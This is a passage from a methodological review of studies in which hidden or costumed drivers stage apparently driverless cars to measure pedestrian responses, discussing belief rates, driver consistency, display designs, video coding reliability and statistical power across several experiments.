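Knowing that somebody believes a car is automated also doesn't tell us what they will do. According to *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, pedestrians may hold back because the person in the car isn't making eye contact, or they may accept shorter gaps because they assume an automated car will always yield. If half of the believers add 0.4 seconds to their critical gap and half subtract 0.4, the average doesn't change, even though all of them have reacted. What people think of the technology matters too. Berge and colleagues cite an online study in which cyclists were more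 inclined to proceed after researchers told them that the car's sensors were reliable.

Other people notice the empty seat and behave as usual. One rider in Delft judged from the car's moderate speed that it would not hit anyone, with or without a driver. Another felt safer knowing it was an experiment. A third noticed the empty seat only while passing the car and looked back out of curiosity. In the street study described in *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, some pedestrians were surprised by the car and others did not notice that it was supposed to be autonomous, but all of them crossed in front of it.

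A good manipulation check should therefore ask whether the person looked into the car, when they looked, what they thought was controlling it, and whether that belief changed what they did. If researchers ask only whether the car was driving itself, they can't distinguish a pedestrian who was convinced and unbothered from one who worked out afterwards that a person was driving.

### How disbelief changes a measured effect

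If a proportion b of participants believe that the car drives itself, the average effect in a study is

observed effect = b × (effect in believers) + (1 − b) × (effect in others)

Suppose that an apparently driverless car adds 0.6 seconds to believers' critical gaps and nothing to anybody else's. The average increase would be 0.52 seconds at Stanford's belief rate of 87%, 0.31 seconds at Nottingham's 52%, and 0.24 seconds at 40%. Two teams could therefore report effects that differ by a factor of two even though believers reacted identically in both studies. The number of participants needed to detect an effect also grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so a study with 52% belief needs almost four times as many people as one in which everybody believes.

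Researchers might try to estimate the effect among believers by dividing the observed effect by b, the share of participants who believed the staging. If 52% believed it, an observed effect of 0.3 seconds would become 0.58 seconds. But if the 20 people in Nottingham who weren't sure count as believers, b is 83% and the corrected effect is only 0.36 seconds.

Dividing by b, the share of people who believe the staging, also assumes that disbelievers react as they would to an ordinary car. Somebody who thinks a stranger is steering the car by remote control might be warier than a believer. If believers added 0.6 seconds to their critical gap and disbelievers added 1 second, the observed effect at 52% belief would be 0.52 × 0.6 + 0.48 × 1.0 = 0.79 seconds, which is larger than the effect among believers.

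Dropping the disbelievers from the analysis doesn't solve the problem either. Cautious people probably look into the car for longer, so they are more likely to notice the empty seat and believe the car is driverless. If researchers then compare the believers with everybody who met the ordinary car, some of the difference will be due to the believers' caution. It is safer to report the effect for all participants and give the believers' results separately.

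A company that wants to know how pedestrians will treat its driverless cars, for example, needs the diluted effect, averaged over everyone who crosses, including people who never look inside. A study that uses a staged car covered in props could overestimate this average if the company's own cars are less conspicuous.

### How accurately a hidden driver can drive

Even people who fully believe the staging respond to how the car moves. In a street study in Munich, *Predictors of cyclists' and pedestrians' behavior in interactions with turning (Automated) vehicles* (2025), the car's apparent automation affected how long people took to cross and how they moved their heads, but the way the car moved had a particularly strong effect on their behaviour. A hidden driver who imitates a machine inaccurately could therefore distort the results more than a few sceptical participants would.

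Fuest, Michalowski and colleagues (2019, *Reproducibility of Driving Profiles*) tested how well a hidden driver can repeat set driving profiles. A driver behind a seat cover drove each profile several times, and the researchers compared the driving with the plan. Participants judged the car's intention correctly 98% of the time when the profile met certain criteria for clarity, and 26% of the time when it was ambiguous.

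The 26% is well below the 50% expected from guessing whether the car would yield, so the ambiguous profiles must have misled people. *Comparison of Methods to Evaluate the Influence of an Automated Vehicle's Driving* (Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler, 2020) reports hidden-driver results that average to the same two percentages. The two papers probably describe the same sessions, so the later one should not count as a replication.

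The driver found more complex profiles harder to follow and had particular trouble stopping completely at an exact point, partly because a small braking error changes where the car stops. A car braking steadily from 30 km/h at 3 metres per second squared needs 11.6 metres to stop. If the driver brakes 10% less hard, it needs 12.9 metres and overshoots by 1.3 metres. At 10 km/h the same error moves the stopping point by only about 14 centimetres, which is another advantage of the low speeds in most of these experiments. A driver who notices the error can brake harder near the end, but this changes the car's movement just when the pedestrian is deciding whether to trust it.

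Fuest and colleagues conclude that hidden drivers are useful for comparing driving profiles that differ greatly but unsuitable for slight differences in speed or acceleration. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver aims to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared in one condition and 3.0 in the other, and that the actual braking varies around each target with a standard deviation of 0.4. If we pick one trial from each condition at random, the stop meant to be gentler will be the harder one about 19% of the time. With targets of 1.5 and 3.5, this would happen about once in 5,000 pairs.

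Random variation of this kind averages out over enough trials, but a consistent difference between conditions does not. If a driver always brakes a little earlier in the costume because it restricts their view, pedestrians may cross sooner in front of the "driverless" car, and the researchers could mistake this for trust in automation.

### Keeping the driver consistent

A hidden driver adapts to the pedestrian. If a pedestrian hesitates and the driver eases off slightly, the pedestrian may see the car slowing and step out. Habibovic and colleagues assumed that people would behave much the same around a hidden driver as around real automation, but they called for more research on whether human drivers' variability undermines that assumption. They also found it hard to repeat encounters consistently in real traffic.

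In Nottingham the driver gave way to every pedestrian who wanted to cross, used the same cautious style in all conditions, and talked constantly with the researcher in the back to make sure they had both seen everyone. Large and colleagues acknowledge that the driving may still have varied subtly with pedestrians' positions and movements. They did not record the car's motion, so nobody can check whether the car approached differently when its display showed a smiling face than when the display was off.

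Logging the car's speed and position throughout each approach would fix this. Researchers could then report the average speed profile and its spread for each condition, and include the actual braking in their analysis. The Munich researchers similarly included vehicle dynamics, age and gender to see whether the effect of apparent automation remained. Cruise control or a speed limiter could also hold the approach speed steady, so the driver controls only the braking.

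In *Too good to be true* (2024), an experiment on whether people accept free gifts from a robot, the wizard practised in a pilot study and followed a detailed script. When he made a mistake, the researchers either did not record that participant's data or added a comment to it. The wizard was also the main researcher and knew the hypotheses, so an exclusion rule that left this choice open gave him some room to influence the results, even unintentionally.

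Researchers running a traffic study could decide beforehand to discard any trial in which the driver starts braking more than a metre from the mark. Someone who hasn't seen how the pedestrian behaved should then use the log to apply the rule. But a strict rule can also bias the results. Drivers are most likely to depart from the plan when a pedestrian does something unexpected, so discarding those trials may remove the most hesitant and the boldest pedestrians. Reporting the results with and without the discarded trials would show how much this matters.

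### What the driver should imitate

Even a driver who can follow a driving profile perfectly has to be given a realistic one. Rothenbücher and colleagues had no standard to copy, and their interviewees could not tell them whether the driving was realistic. Of the 22 people who said whether the car did what they expected, 19 said yes, even though the driver deliberately imitated faulty detection on one of the days. Most of them had probably never encountered a driverless car and had little to compare it with. A high belief rate is therefore poor evidence that the driving was realistic.

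Hidden drivers often imitate a machine by driving cautiously, as in Nottingham. Berge and colleagues note that automated vehicles often drive conservatively but sometimes brake for no good reason, which is known as phantom braking. A considerate human driver who brakes gently, and only when somebody wants to cross, reproduces the caution but not the phantom braking.

There is also no single automated driving style to imitate, because companies program their cars differently and a software update may change how a car approaches a crossing. Researchers can now record real driverless cars and train a wizard to copy them, but the result applies only to one company's software at one time. A paper that uses such a recording should name the company, the place and the date.

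People can also interpret the same movement differently depending on who seems to be driving. Berge and colleagues cite a study in which some pedestrians took a car's creeping forward for poor human driving, while others took it for advanced automation. Researchers studying how people respond to a driving style therefore need to test it both with and without a visible driver.

Results would stay useful for longer if researchers tested a range of braking profiles, from early and gentle to late and hard, and reported how people responded to each. When a company changed its software, it could look up the profile closest to its car's new behaviour. Fuest and colleagues' findings suggest that a hidden driver could cover this range only in coarse steps. Finer comparisons would need a program-controlled or simulated car.

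## Street studies with pedestrians who do not know they are in a study

In a street study, pedestrians meet the staged car on their way to a lecture or to lunch, perhaps with friends, and nobody has told them that the car will stop. Recruited participants waiting at a kerb usually have no such errands or companions. But researchers running a street study can't control who turns up, when they arrive or what else is happening on the road.

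### How people react to an empty driver's seat

Rothenbücher and colleagues borrowed the breaching experiment, which deliberately breaks a social expectation, from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. People may look to others for a sign that something odd is going on, try to repair the situation with a joke, or become embarrassed, nervous or angry. The harder they find it to carry on, the more they must have relied on the expectation. If pedestrians depend on drivers, an empty driver's seat should make them stop, look for somebody in the car or keep out of its way.

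The Stanford team filmed 49 people where the exit of a car park crosses a pavement, and another 18 at a traffic circle busy with cyclists. Many people looked for the driver, but nearly everyone took a normal path in front of the car. Two people walked around it, both on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later and then briefly started again. Two of the 49 people at the car park is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 14%. This percentage excludes the traffic circle because the team mainly observed cyclists there.

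The restart disturbed people more than the empty seat did. Some stopped or slowed down and repeatedly searched for a driver. One person had waited to see what the car would do, started to cross, and stopped again when it moved. The driver changed several things on the second day, so the restart may not explain every difference between the days. But it probably caused the hesitation, because people hesitated just after the car moved.

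Pedestrians were also forgiving. Only one seemed upset when the car crept forward, saying "if it were a person I'd have a really negative reaction". Of the 13 interviewees who described the driving style, 12 did so positively, with words such as "safe" and "smooth". Breaching experiments often provoke worse reactions. The stickers may explain the difference, because pedestrians could read that the car was an autonomous car from Stanford, while people in a breaching experiment usually get no explanation for what they see.

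Rothenbücher and colleagues concluded that most pedestrians will behave normally around a driverless car, and that designers may not need to replace the driver's gaze with special lights or a robotic face. But the study included no trials with a visible driver, so it did not measure how pedestrians normally behaved at that site. Pedestrians had the right of way there and cars leaving the car park had to stop, so most people would presumably have walked in front of any car. Some might also have walked around a car with a visible driver if it had lurched at them.

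A comparison with a visible driver would have needed far more people. If 4% of pedestrians walked around a driverless car and 1% walked around an ordinary one, researchers would need about 420 pedestrians in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold.

### Crossing in front of a car that has stopped

In *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, every pedestrian crossed in front of a car made to look driverless, although it had no external display. *Visualizing implicit eHMI for autonomous vehicles* (2019), a video from the same project, reports that the pedestrians hesitated little and that most paid little attention to the car's driverless appearance. The researchers suggest that the car's motion may be enough of a signal in routine encounters.

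This is good evidence that people don't need a display to cross in front of a car that stops for them at a crosswalk, but weaker evidence that displays are useless. A display is most useful while the car is still slowing down and the pedestrian has to guess whether it will stop. Someone who waits an extra second for the car to stop completely still counts as having crossed, so the result would be the same if a display saved them that second. Controlled experiments on a closed road or in virtual reality can measure this delay. Large and colleagues describe virtual reality as the most common way to compare such signals.

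### Groups and people walking alone

Li and colleagues used the method to study 130 pedestrians on the road in the Netherlands. People behaved differently around the hidden-driver car than around an ordinary one. Groups looked at the ordinary car for less time than people walking alone did, but they looked at the apparently driverless car for longer.

A possible explanation is that people in a group share the task of watching an ordinary car, since only one of them needs to check that it is stopping, but when they see an empty driver's seat, they point it out to each other. If so, some of the extra looking comes from conversation rather than caution.

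The group effect also complicates comparisons between studies. Suppose that people walking alone look at an ordinary car for 2.0 seconds and at a driverless one for 2.5, while people in groups look for 1.6 and 3.0 seconds. The absence of a driver then adds 0.5 seconds for people alone and 1.4 seconds for people in groups. The average increase would be 0.68 seconds at a site where 20% of pedestrians walk in groups, and 1.22 seconds at a site where 80% do. Two teams could therefore measure different increases only because one filmed at lunchtime, when more people were in groups, and wrongly conclude that their towns differ in their attitudes to automation.

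People in a group also influence each other, so researchers can't treat them as independent observations. If pedestrians walk in threes and the correlation between members of a group is 0.5, the effective sample size is the number of people divided by 2 (1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5). A study of 520 pedestrians would then be as informative as one of 260 people walking alone. An experiment with one participant at a time avoids this problem, but it can't show how groups behave.

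### Playing with the car and harassing it

Large and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Currano and colleagues in Mexico, in which people played with the staged car to test what its sensors could do. The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public's Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles* reports that some pedestrians in Mexico City nudged their friends towards the car or walked directly in front of it. In Colima, a more rural area, people were warier and more likely to let the car go first.

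The playful reaction makes sense if people assume the car must stop for them. Rothenbücher and colleagues argued that pedestrians don't need to stare at a driverless car to make it give way, because software has no moods or impulses. Someone who believes this also has less reason to fear stepping out in front of it.

In *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020) describe more hostile behaviour, which they call "griefing". The term comes from online games, where it means deliberately harassing other players by using the game in unintended ways. The researchers preferred it to "bullying" because some of the pedestrians meant no harm, though even a harmless prank can delay a car. The paper's companion video covers ten incidents, ranging from playful to aggressive, from five studies in three countries over four years.

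Ten incidents show that griefing happens, but they are too few to estimate how its frequency varies between countries. The cars carried fake laser scanners and stickers reading "Driverless Vehicle", which may have encouraged people to test them. Still, the staging alone probably does not explain the behaviour, since Uber and Waymo had already described vandalism against their own automated vehicles.

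Unplanned behaviour of this kind is a good reason to run street studies. Laboratory participants are unlikely to push a friend in front of a car while an experimenter watches, and a researcher who hadn't thought of the possibility would not have included it among the available responses.

### Comparing one place with another

The difference between Mexico City and Colima may not reflect attitudes to automation, since pedestrians in Colima might wait for any car, perhaps because local drivers seldom give way. Suppose that 60% of people in one town wait for a driverless car and 58% wait for an ordinary one, while in another town the figures are 30% and 28%. If researchers compared only the driverless figures, pedestrians in the first town would seem twice as wary of driverless cars, although the empty seat raised the share who waited by only two percentage points in each town. To compare places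 fairly, researchers need an ordinary car at every site, and both cars need to follow the same driving profile.

Familiarity with automated cars also varies by place. The Drive reports that the researchers moved their work abroad partly because people in the San Francisco Bay Area were used to seeing them. But in the Netherlands, one person told the researchers, "We were trying to run away from it. It's creepy." Some differences between countries that look cultural may therefore be due to how new automated cars are to people there.

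Swisstech's *How people on foot react to automated vehicles* describes a two-day study in Thalwil, Switzerland, in June 2022 that used no hidden driver. A Hyundai with an approved automated system parked itself in front of a supermarket with nobody on board, while researchers from Empa, a Swiss federal laboratory, and their partners filmed and interviewed passers-by. Older pedestrians looked for eye contact with someone responsible for the car and were more afraid of the technology. Younger people trusted it more or were barely impressed.

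The Stanford and Nottingham studies both took place on university campuses, where most pedestrians are young. If older people elsewhere hesitate more than younger ones, as they did in the Swiss study, the campus studies underestimate how much people hesitate on an ordinary high street.

### Three displays in Nottingham

In Nottingham, Large and colleagues filmed 520 pedestrians at three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing place. They tested whether human-like features on an external display would change how people crossed, comparing three displays with a car whose display was switched off.

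The first display was a face on a panel at the front of the bonnet. Its eyes moved from side to side, and when somebody was waiting, they turned towards that person and the face smiled and showed a speech bubble reading "I am giving way". The second display showed a picture of a car and the words "giving way" on the same panel, while a moving light on a strip above the windscreen showed which side the pedestrian was on. The third used only the strip, on which a cluster of lights imitated a single eye that scanned the road, narrowed and blinked. The blinks spelled "I, AV" in Morse code, according to *I, AV* (Large, Hallewell and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same pedestrians.

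The table sets the results from the video beside those from the survey, which 64 people answered.

| Display | Pedestrians filmed | Average glance time | Made a hand gesture | Confident they understood it | Trusted its message | Average liking (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 276 | 2.9 s | 9.1% | 15 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 4.1 |
| Car picture | 71 | 2.3 s | 18.3% | 16 of 23 | 16 of 23 | 3.7 |
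| Blinking eye | 74 | 1.9 s | 21.6% | 4 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 3.6 |
| Switched off | 99 | 1.9 s | 9.1% | – | – | – |

People looked at the car about 50% longer when it showed the face than when the display was off. They also took longer to cross, averaging 8.5 seconds with the face, 8.0 with the car picture and 7.6 with the display off. Large and colleagues attribute the extra time to curiosity rather than confusion, because most survey respondents understood the face. The camera footage didn't show whether people were looking at the display or at the rest of the car.

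If we treat the pedestrians as independent, the differences between the face and no display are statistically convincing, with p-values of 0.004 for crossing time and below 0.001 for glance time. The differences between the face and the car picture are less convincing, with p-values of 0.020 and 0.040. Four conditions make six possible pairs, and a strict correction for testing all six would require a p-value below about 0.008. Unless the published values already include a correction, the study provides only weak evidence that a face holds attention better than a picture of a car.

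Crowding is another possible reason for the slower crossings. The team coded roughly 32 minutes of video for each display, but 276 pedestrians met the face and only 71 met the car picture, so the crossings were almost four times as busy when the face was on. People tend to walk more slowly in a crowd, and Li and colleagues found that groups look longer at a driverless car. These effects would produce the pattern in Nottingham even if the face itself had no effect.

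Some pedestrians stopped to take photographs, but the 0.9-second increase in average crossing time with the face, compared with no display, seems more likely to have come from many people crossing slightly more slowly. If one in ten had stopped for nine seconds, the average would have risen by the same amount, but the standard deviation would have risen from 1.9 to about 3.3 seconds. With the face, it was only 2.0 seconds. People may have crossed more slowly because they were looking at the face or because the crossing was crowded.

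The researchers recorded whether people crossed alone or in groups, so they could limit the comparison to people who crossed alone. In a new study, they could also switch displays after every lap of the route, since a display, unlike a seat costume, can be changed at the press of a button. Each display would then get a similar share of the busy periods between lectures.

Even with equal crowds, the study couldn't have shown whether human features themselves make a difference. The face and the car picture had written words and a panel at the front of the car, and the blinking eye had neither. People may have understood the eye poorly because it was abstract, had no text or wasn't seen. Large and colleagues acknowledge that they tested complete designs without controlling each feature separately. To isolate the effect of the face, they would need to show the same words on the same panel with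 and without it.

The driver was still hidden when the display was switched off, so that condition doesn't show how pedestrians respond to ordinary driving either. The Nottingham results can help a designer choose between displays, but they don't measure the effect of an empty driver's seat.

### What people did and what they said they wanted

Almost all the pedestrians in Nottingham crossed in front of the car, whatever its display showed. In the video, only four of the 520 crossed behind it, three with the face on and one with the display off. More than 80% in every condition kept up their speed. These results are less impressive than they sound because the car gave way to everybody, and at the three zebra crossings a pedestrian would have had to leave the marked crossing to go behind it.

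Sixty-three people (12%) made a hand gesture. Forty-seven of the gestures seemed to thank the car or its driver, nine signalled that the person meant to cross, and seven seemed to address the driver directly. People waved no more often at the face than at the car with its display switched off, and about twice as often at the car picture and the blinking eye, although Large and colleagues take the gestures as support for human-like displays. Some people may have waved out of habit or because they believed somebody was driving. When a crossing was busy, one person may also have waved on behalf of a group. That would lower the rate for the face, but not for the switched-off display, because the crossings were much quieter then.

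Survey respondents said they had relied mainly on the car's movement. When asked what information was most important in their decision to cross, they gave 62 answers, of which 25 were the car's speed, 18 its distance, 7 its position in the road and only 10 the display. Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, 17 had noticed the display before they decided, and 10 said it had influenced them. All 10 had seen either the face or the car picture.

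The researchers also asked pedestrians what other information they would expect an automated vehicle or its occupants to communicate. Of the 35 answers, 25 named an explicit signal such as a gesture, a light, a sound or eye contact, and 10 named speed or behaviour. Large and colleagues conclude that people want explicit communication even though they mostly cross without it.

The wording of the question may explain some of this difference. People who have just named speed as the most important information will probably think of something else when asked about "other" information, and the word "communicate" suggests a signal. People can also want a display for reassurance even if they can cross safely without it. A company could reasonably fit one to make pedestrians more comfortable, but it shouldn't cite these answers as evidence that pedestrians couldn't cross without one.

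The ratings don't clearly favour the face either. Respondents liked it slightly more than the other two displays, but the differences weren't statistically significant, and more of them trusted the car picture. *Ghost Busting*, also by Large and colleagues, included an early summary of the survey and reported that the car picture had the clearest message. The full paper, however, reports 15 positive answers on clarity for the face and 14 for the picture. A difference of one answer means very little with 23 respondents for each.

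The people who answered the survey were also unusual. Six of the 43 who had been waiting (14%) said they crossed behind the car, took another route or changed their mind about crossing. On the video, only 0.8% of pedestrians crossed behind it. The video would have missed some people who never crossed, but the way people were selected for the survey is an obvious reason for such a large difference. The researchers approached people whose encounters with the car had been particularly noticeable, and those people then decided whether to answer. Their opinions help explain why someone avoided the car, but they can't be used to estimate how many people would.

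### Turning video into data

Researchers have to code hours of video, and some behaviours are much easier to code than others. Crossing a road is easy to identify, but whether someone hesitated is often a matter of opinion. The Federal Highway Administration compared on-street counts of pedestrian crossings in Washington, DC, with counts from video. At one site, the two methods gave the same count in two of three 15-minute sessions, and in the other they gave 25 and 24 crossings.

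Madigan, Lee and Merat (2021), in *Validating a methodology for understanding pedestrian – vehicle interactions*, tested a more detailed coding scheme on 50 encounters at a British junction. Some coders watched from the street, while others used video from a nearby rooftop. Coders were highly consistent. Observers on the street seemed better placed to catch gestures and other subtle signals, while video was better for timing and the exact order of events.

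The Nottingham team adapted this scheme for their video. Judging by this evidence, their crossing times are probably more reliable than their gesture counts, although a camera inside the car has a closer view than one on a roof. Two researchers independently coded a quarter of the material and agreed on 77% of the codes overall, above the team's minimum of 70%.

A figure of 77% can be less reassuring than it looks, because coders agree on some things by chance. Suppose that two coders sort pedestrians into those who kept up their speed and those who didn't, and that each puts 80% in the first category at random. They will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pedestrians without having looked at the video. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of reliability, corrects for this:

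κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 77% observed and 68% chance agreement, kappa is 0.09/0.32 = 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The Nottingham figure covers many kinds of behaviour, so 0.28 isn't an estimate of its true kappa. A study should report chance-corrected agreement for each behaviour it draws conclusions from.

Coders' expectations can also affect the results. The Nottingham coders were experienced researchers who divided the work by day, and a second coder checked one display condition from each day, so they probably knew which display was on. A coder who expects the face to attract attention might judge glances at it to be slightly longer. The average glance time differed by only 0.6 seconds between the face and the car picture, so even a small bias would matter. The cameras were inside the car and pointed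 outwards, so the team could remove the sound and any sign of the display from the video, cut it into clips, and give them to the coders in random order.

Hesitation is harder to code, even when coders don't know the condition. Large and colleagues point out in *I, AV* that someone already at the kerb when the car appears looks hesitant because they have to stand still while they decide. Someone still walking towards the crossing can have the same doubts but not look hesitant, because they can decide without slowing down.

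A pedestrian who reached the kerb at the last moment had less time to read the display than one who was already waiting, and the Nottingham driver may have braked later and harder for the late arrival. Researchers could account for these differences by recording how far away the car was when each pedestrian reached the kerb, and by analysing people who were already waiting separately from those who were still walking. They would need a log of the car's movement and enough pedestrians in each group.

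## Closed-road experiments with recruited participants

On a closed road, researchers can decide when each person first sees the car. In a Delft study, *Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles* (Rodríguez Palmeiro, 2017), pedestrians waited with their backs to the road. When the car was 70 metres away and travelling at 25 km/h, its driver flashed the headlights, and an experimenter told the pedestrian to turn round. Nobody was looking at a phone, and everybody had about the same time to decide.

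Researchers can also show the same person both kinds of car, which removes much of the variation between cautious and bold people from the comparison. Suppose critical gaps have a standard deviation of 2 seconds and a person's gaps for the two cars correlate at 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of half a second, researchers would need about 130 people if each person meets both cars, or about 500 in total if separate groups meet each car.

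Repeated encounters can also help participants work out what the study is about. A random order spreads the effects of practice and boredom evenly over the conditions, but participants can still notice that the driver keeps changing. In Delft, an experimenter asked after each of 20 encounters whether the person had seen anything different from an ordinary car and, if so, whether it had influenced their decision. After a few rounds, participants were presumably looking for differences.

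Recruited participants have no errand of their own, so in their car-park experiment in Toyota City, Japan, Liu and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had parked at a shopping centre and needed to reach the lift. Participants then walked across. The pedestrians in Gothenburg and Delft only indicated when they would cross, so misjudging a gap put them in no danger. If this makes people equally bold in front of every car, the comparison between cars is still valid. But if an empty driver's seat affects people's behaviour mainly by frightening them, an experiment without danger could miss most of the effect.

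### A driver who looks away

In Gothenburg, Habibovic and colleagues recruited 13 people who walked often and knew the street. Each participant first had an introductory encounter in which the fake driver sought eye contact. In three of the eight encounters that followed, the car approached at 7 km/h without slowing while the fake driver sought eye contact, talked on the phone or read a newspaper. The pedestrian signalled when crossing would have become uncomfortable.

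In another three encounters, with the same three kinds of driver behaviour, the pedestrian faced the experimenter while the car approached. The pedestrian turned round only after the car had stopped about 2 metres from the imaginary crossing, and then said whether they would cross. In the last two encounters, one with a moving car and one with a stationary car, the driver's seat was empty.

People were less willing to cross when the driver was on the phone or reading. Eye contact made the encounter calmer. Habibovic and colleagues concluded that an automated vehicle must make its intentions clear through an external display, its own movement or both.

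The experiment gives little information about whether a car's movement alone can replace eye contact, because the participants never saw the car give way. It either kept going or stopped behind their backs. A person who turns round to find a stationary car cannot judge how it approached, so they have to rely more on the driver than pedestrians in ordinary traffic do. To test whether braking is enough, researchers would need to show people the car slowing down, both with an attentive driver and with an inattentive one.

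The participants seem to have thought that a driver who was phoning or reading was careless, so their reluctance is good evidence of how people respond to distracted human drivers but weaker evidence of how they respond to automated vehicles.

The encounter with an empty driver's seat confused some participants. It also always came last, after seven encounters with somebody in the seat, so its effect can't be separated from those of practice and surprise. With only 13 people, the percentages are also very uncertain. If 10 of the 13 had refused to cross, the 95% confidence interval would have run from 46% to 95%.

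### A newspaper, a sign and the same gap

Rodríguez Palmeiro tested 24 students aged 19 to 30. A fake driver sat at the wheel of a Toyota Prius while a passenger controlled it with a joystick. Each student met the car 20 times. In each of five conditions, it came from the left or the right and either stopped or drove on, with the order randomised. The car slowed from 25 km/h to between 10 and 15 km/h about 20 metres from the student.

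The students had to step forward at the first moment they would cross and step back at the last moment they still would, without ever stepping onto the road. Rodríguez Palmeiro measured the critical gap at the step back, so each value is one student's own limit, not the 50% point of a fitted curve.

| Condition | Control | Average critical gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | Wheel and pedals | 5.74 s | 1.69 s |
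| Ordinary car | Joystick | 6.17 s | 1.87 s |
| Fake driver reading a newspaper | Joystick | 6.13 s | 2.02 s |
| "Self-driving" signs on bonnet and door | Joystick | 6.14 s | 2.04 s |
| "Self-driving" sign on roof | Joystick | 6.44 s | 2.06 s |

People seem to have left gaps 0.4 to 0.7 seconds longer in front of the apparently automated cars than in front of the ordinary car in the first row. But the car also went faster when somebody drove it with the wheel and pedals. Rodríguez Palmeiro had suspected this would happen, so she had added an ordinary car driven by joystick. Compared with that car, the difference was close to zero for the newspaper and for the signs on the bonnet and door, and 0.27 seconds for the roof sign. She found no statistically significant difference between any of the conditions when she tested the gaps in metres.

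Yet 20 of the 24 students had noticed the signs, and 14 of those said the signs had influenced their decision. Twenty had also noticed the newspaper, and 19 of those said it had influenced them. Seven students felt less safe or more doubtful because of the signs, while three thought the car would be sure to stop. These opposite reactions could partly cancel out in the average. The repeated questions may also have encouraged students to report an influence too weak to change when they stepped back.

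Many students didn't believe that the car was automated either. Of the 20 who answered the question, 9 thought the car drove itself at least some of the time, 9 thought a person always drove it and 2 weren't sure, although Rodríguez Palmeiro describes the believers as a majority. The disbelief may have weakened any effect of the signs and the newspaper.

### What the Delft result can rule out

An experiment that finds no significant difference can still leave room for a large one. A paired test with 24 people has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only if the effect is at least about 0.6 standard deviations. The relevant standard deviation is that of each person's difference between two conditions:

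SD of differences = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two conditions, and r is the correlation between them. Rodríguez Palmeiro reports a rank correlation of 0.55 between the roof sign condition and the ordinary car driven by joystick. The formula then gives 1.87 seconds, so the experiment could reliably detect only changes of at least about 0.6 × 1.87 = 1.1 seconds. The same calculation gives 1.3 seconds for the newspaper and 1.4 for the signs on the bonnet and door. All three thresholds are about twice the effect of vehicle speed in Petzoldt's experiment.

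Averaging the three apparently automated conditions makes the comparison a little more precise. Their mean is 6.24 seconds, against 6.17 for the ordinary car driven by joystick, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −0.7 to 0.8 seconds. This is good evidence against a change of 2 seconds but little evidence for or against a change of half a second, which an experiment of this size would detect only about a quarter of the time.

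These figures are approximate because they combine rank correlations with averages from slightly different numbers of people. Rodríguez Palmeiro and de Winter (2018) published the underlying data in *Supplementary data for the following article*, so other researchers can calculate each person's differences directly.

To show that people treat two cars alike, researchers should first choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They can then run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out anything larger. With a limit of half a second either way and the variation seen in Delft, they would need about 100 people for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, even if the true difference were zero. More encounters per condition would reduce the number of people needed by averaging out some of each person's inconsistency.

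Sander van der Kint, who worked on the experiment, told van Dijk, an editor at Delft's university news site, that the set-up had not been ideal. He wanted to repeat the study in a simulator so that people could actually cross. That would make the task more natural, but a simulator study with 24 people could easily miss the same half-second effect.

### Explaining a display before people meet it

Most people could read and roughly understand the word on Delft's signs, but a new display may need an explanation. Liu and colleagues tested how much an explanation would help. Their 32 participants, aged 23 to 68, met the car 20 times in four blocks of five. In the first block, a fake driver waved them across. In the second, the car had no visible driver, and in the third and fourth it had no visible driver but did have a display.

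The display showed a Japanese word meaning the car was not moving. It lit up only after the car had stopped, so it could help people judge whether the car would stay there but not whether it would stop in the first place. The researchers chose the wording partly because it was vague. A reader might think the car had broken down, so an explanation could help considerably.

Before the fourth block, the researchers explained that the message appeared when the car had detected a pedestrian and stopped. After the person had crossed, the message would blink twice and go out, and the car would leave. The researchers explained this with a document and a demonstration, answered questions, and continued only when each participant had understood.

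| Share of encounters in which participants | Driver waving | No driver, no display | Display | Display after explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strongly agreed that the car's intention was easy to understand | 59.4% | 22.5% | 54.4% | 66.3% |
| strongly agreed that its behaviour was easy to predict | 56.3% | 18.1% | 42.5% | 60.6% |
| strongly disagreed that its behaviour was dangerous | 51.9% | 21.3% | 30.6% | 38.1% |

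Ratings fell sharply without a driver or display and recovered when the display was added. Once the display had been explained, ratings no longer differed significantly from those for the waving driver on any of the six questions. Participants agreed that they had hesitated in 42.5% of encounters without a driver or display, compared with 14.4% with the waving driver and 18.1% with the unexplained display.

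Everyone completed the blocks in the same order, so some of the improvement after the researchers explained the display may have come from practice. By then, participants had already watched the display's whole sequence five times and met a car that stopped for them 15 times. A second group that met the display ten times without an explanation could have shown how much of the improvement was due to practice. But practice can't easily explain the earlier fall in ratings, because familiarity should have made the second block feel easier than the first.

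The driverless condition removed both the driver and the driver's wave, so a driver who sat still would have been a fairer and probably more typical comparison. The statistical tests are also hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues used a method intended for independent observations, although the 160 ratings in each block came from only 32 people.

All of these results are ratings. The participants walked across the road, but the researchers left the analysis of the crossing videos for later work, so the table doesn't show whether an explained display made anyone start crossing sooner.

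### Lights that passers-by took for a police car

Few pedestrians will get a demonstration before they meet a driverless taxi. Hensch, Neumann and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of a light-based communication approach as an external HMI*, tested lights on people who had received no explanation. This was a street study, not a closed-road experiment. They drove a van through a university car park in Chemnitz, Germany, with its driver either visible or hidden in a seat costume, and interviewed 173 passers-by.

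A bar on the van's roof showed cyan lights. A steady light meant the van was in automated mode, a flashing light meant it was approaching, and a sweeping light meant a pedestrian could cross. In a fourth condition, the bar was off. Each person judged only the condition they happened to encounter.

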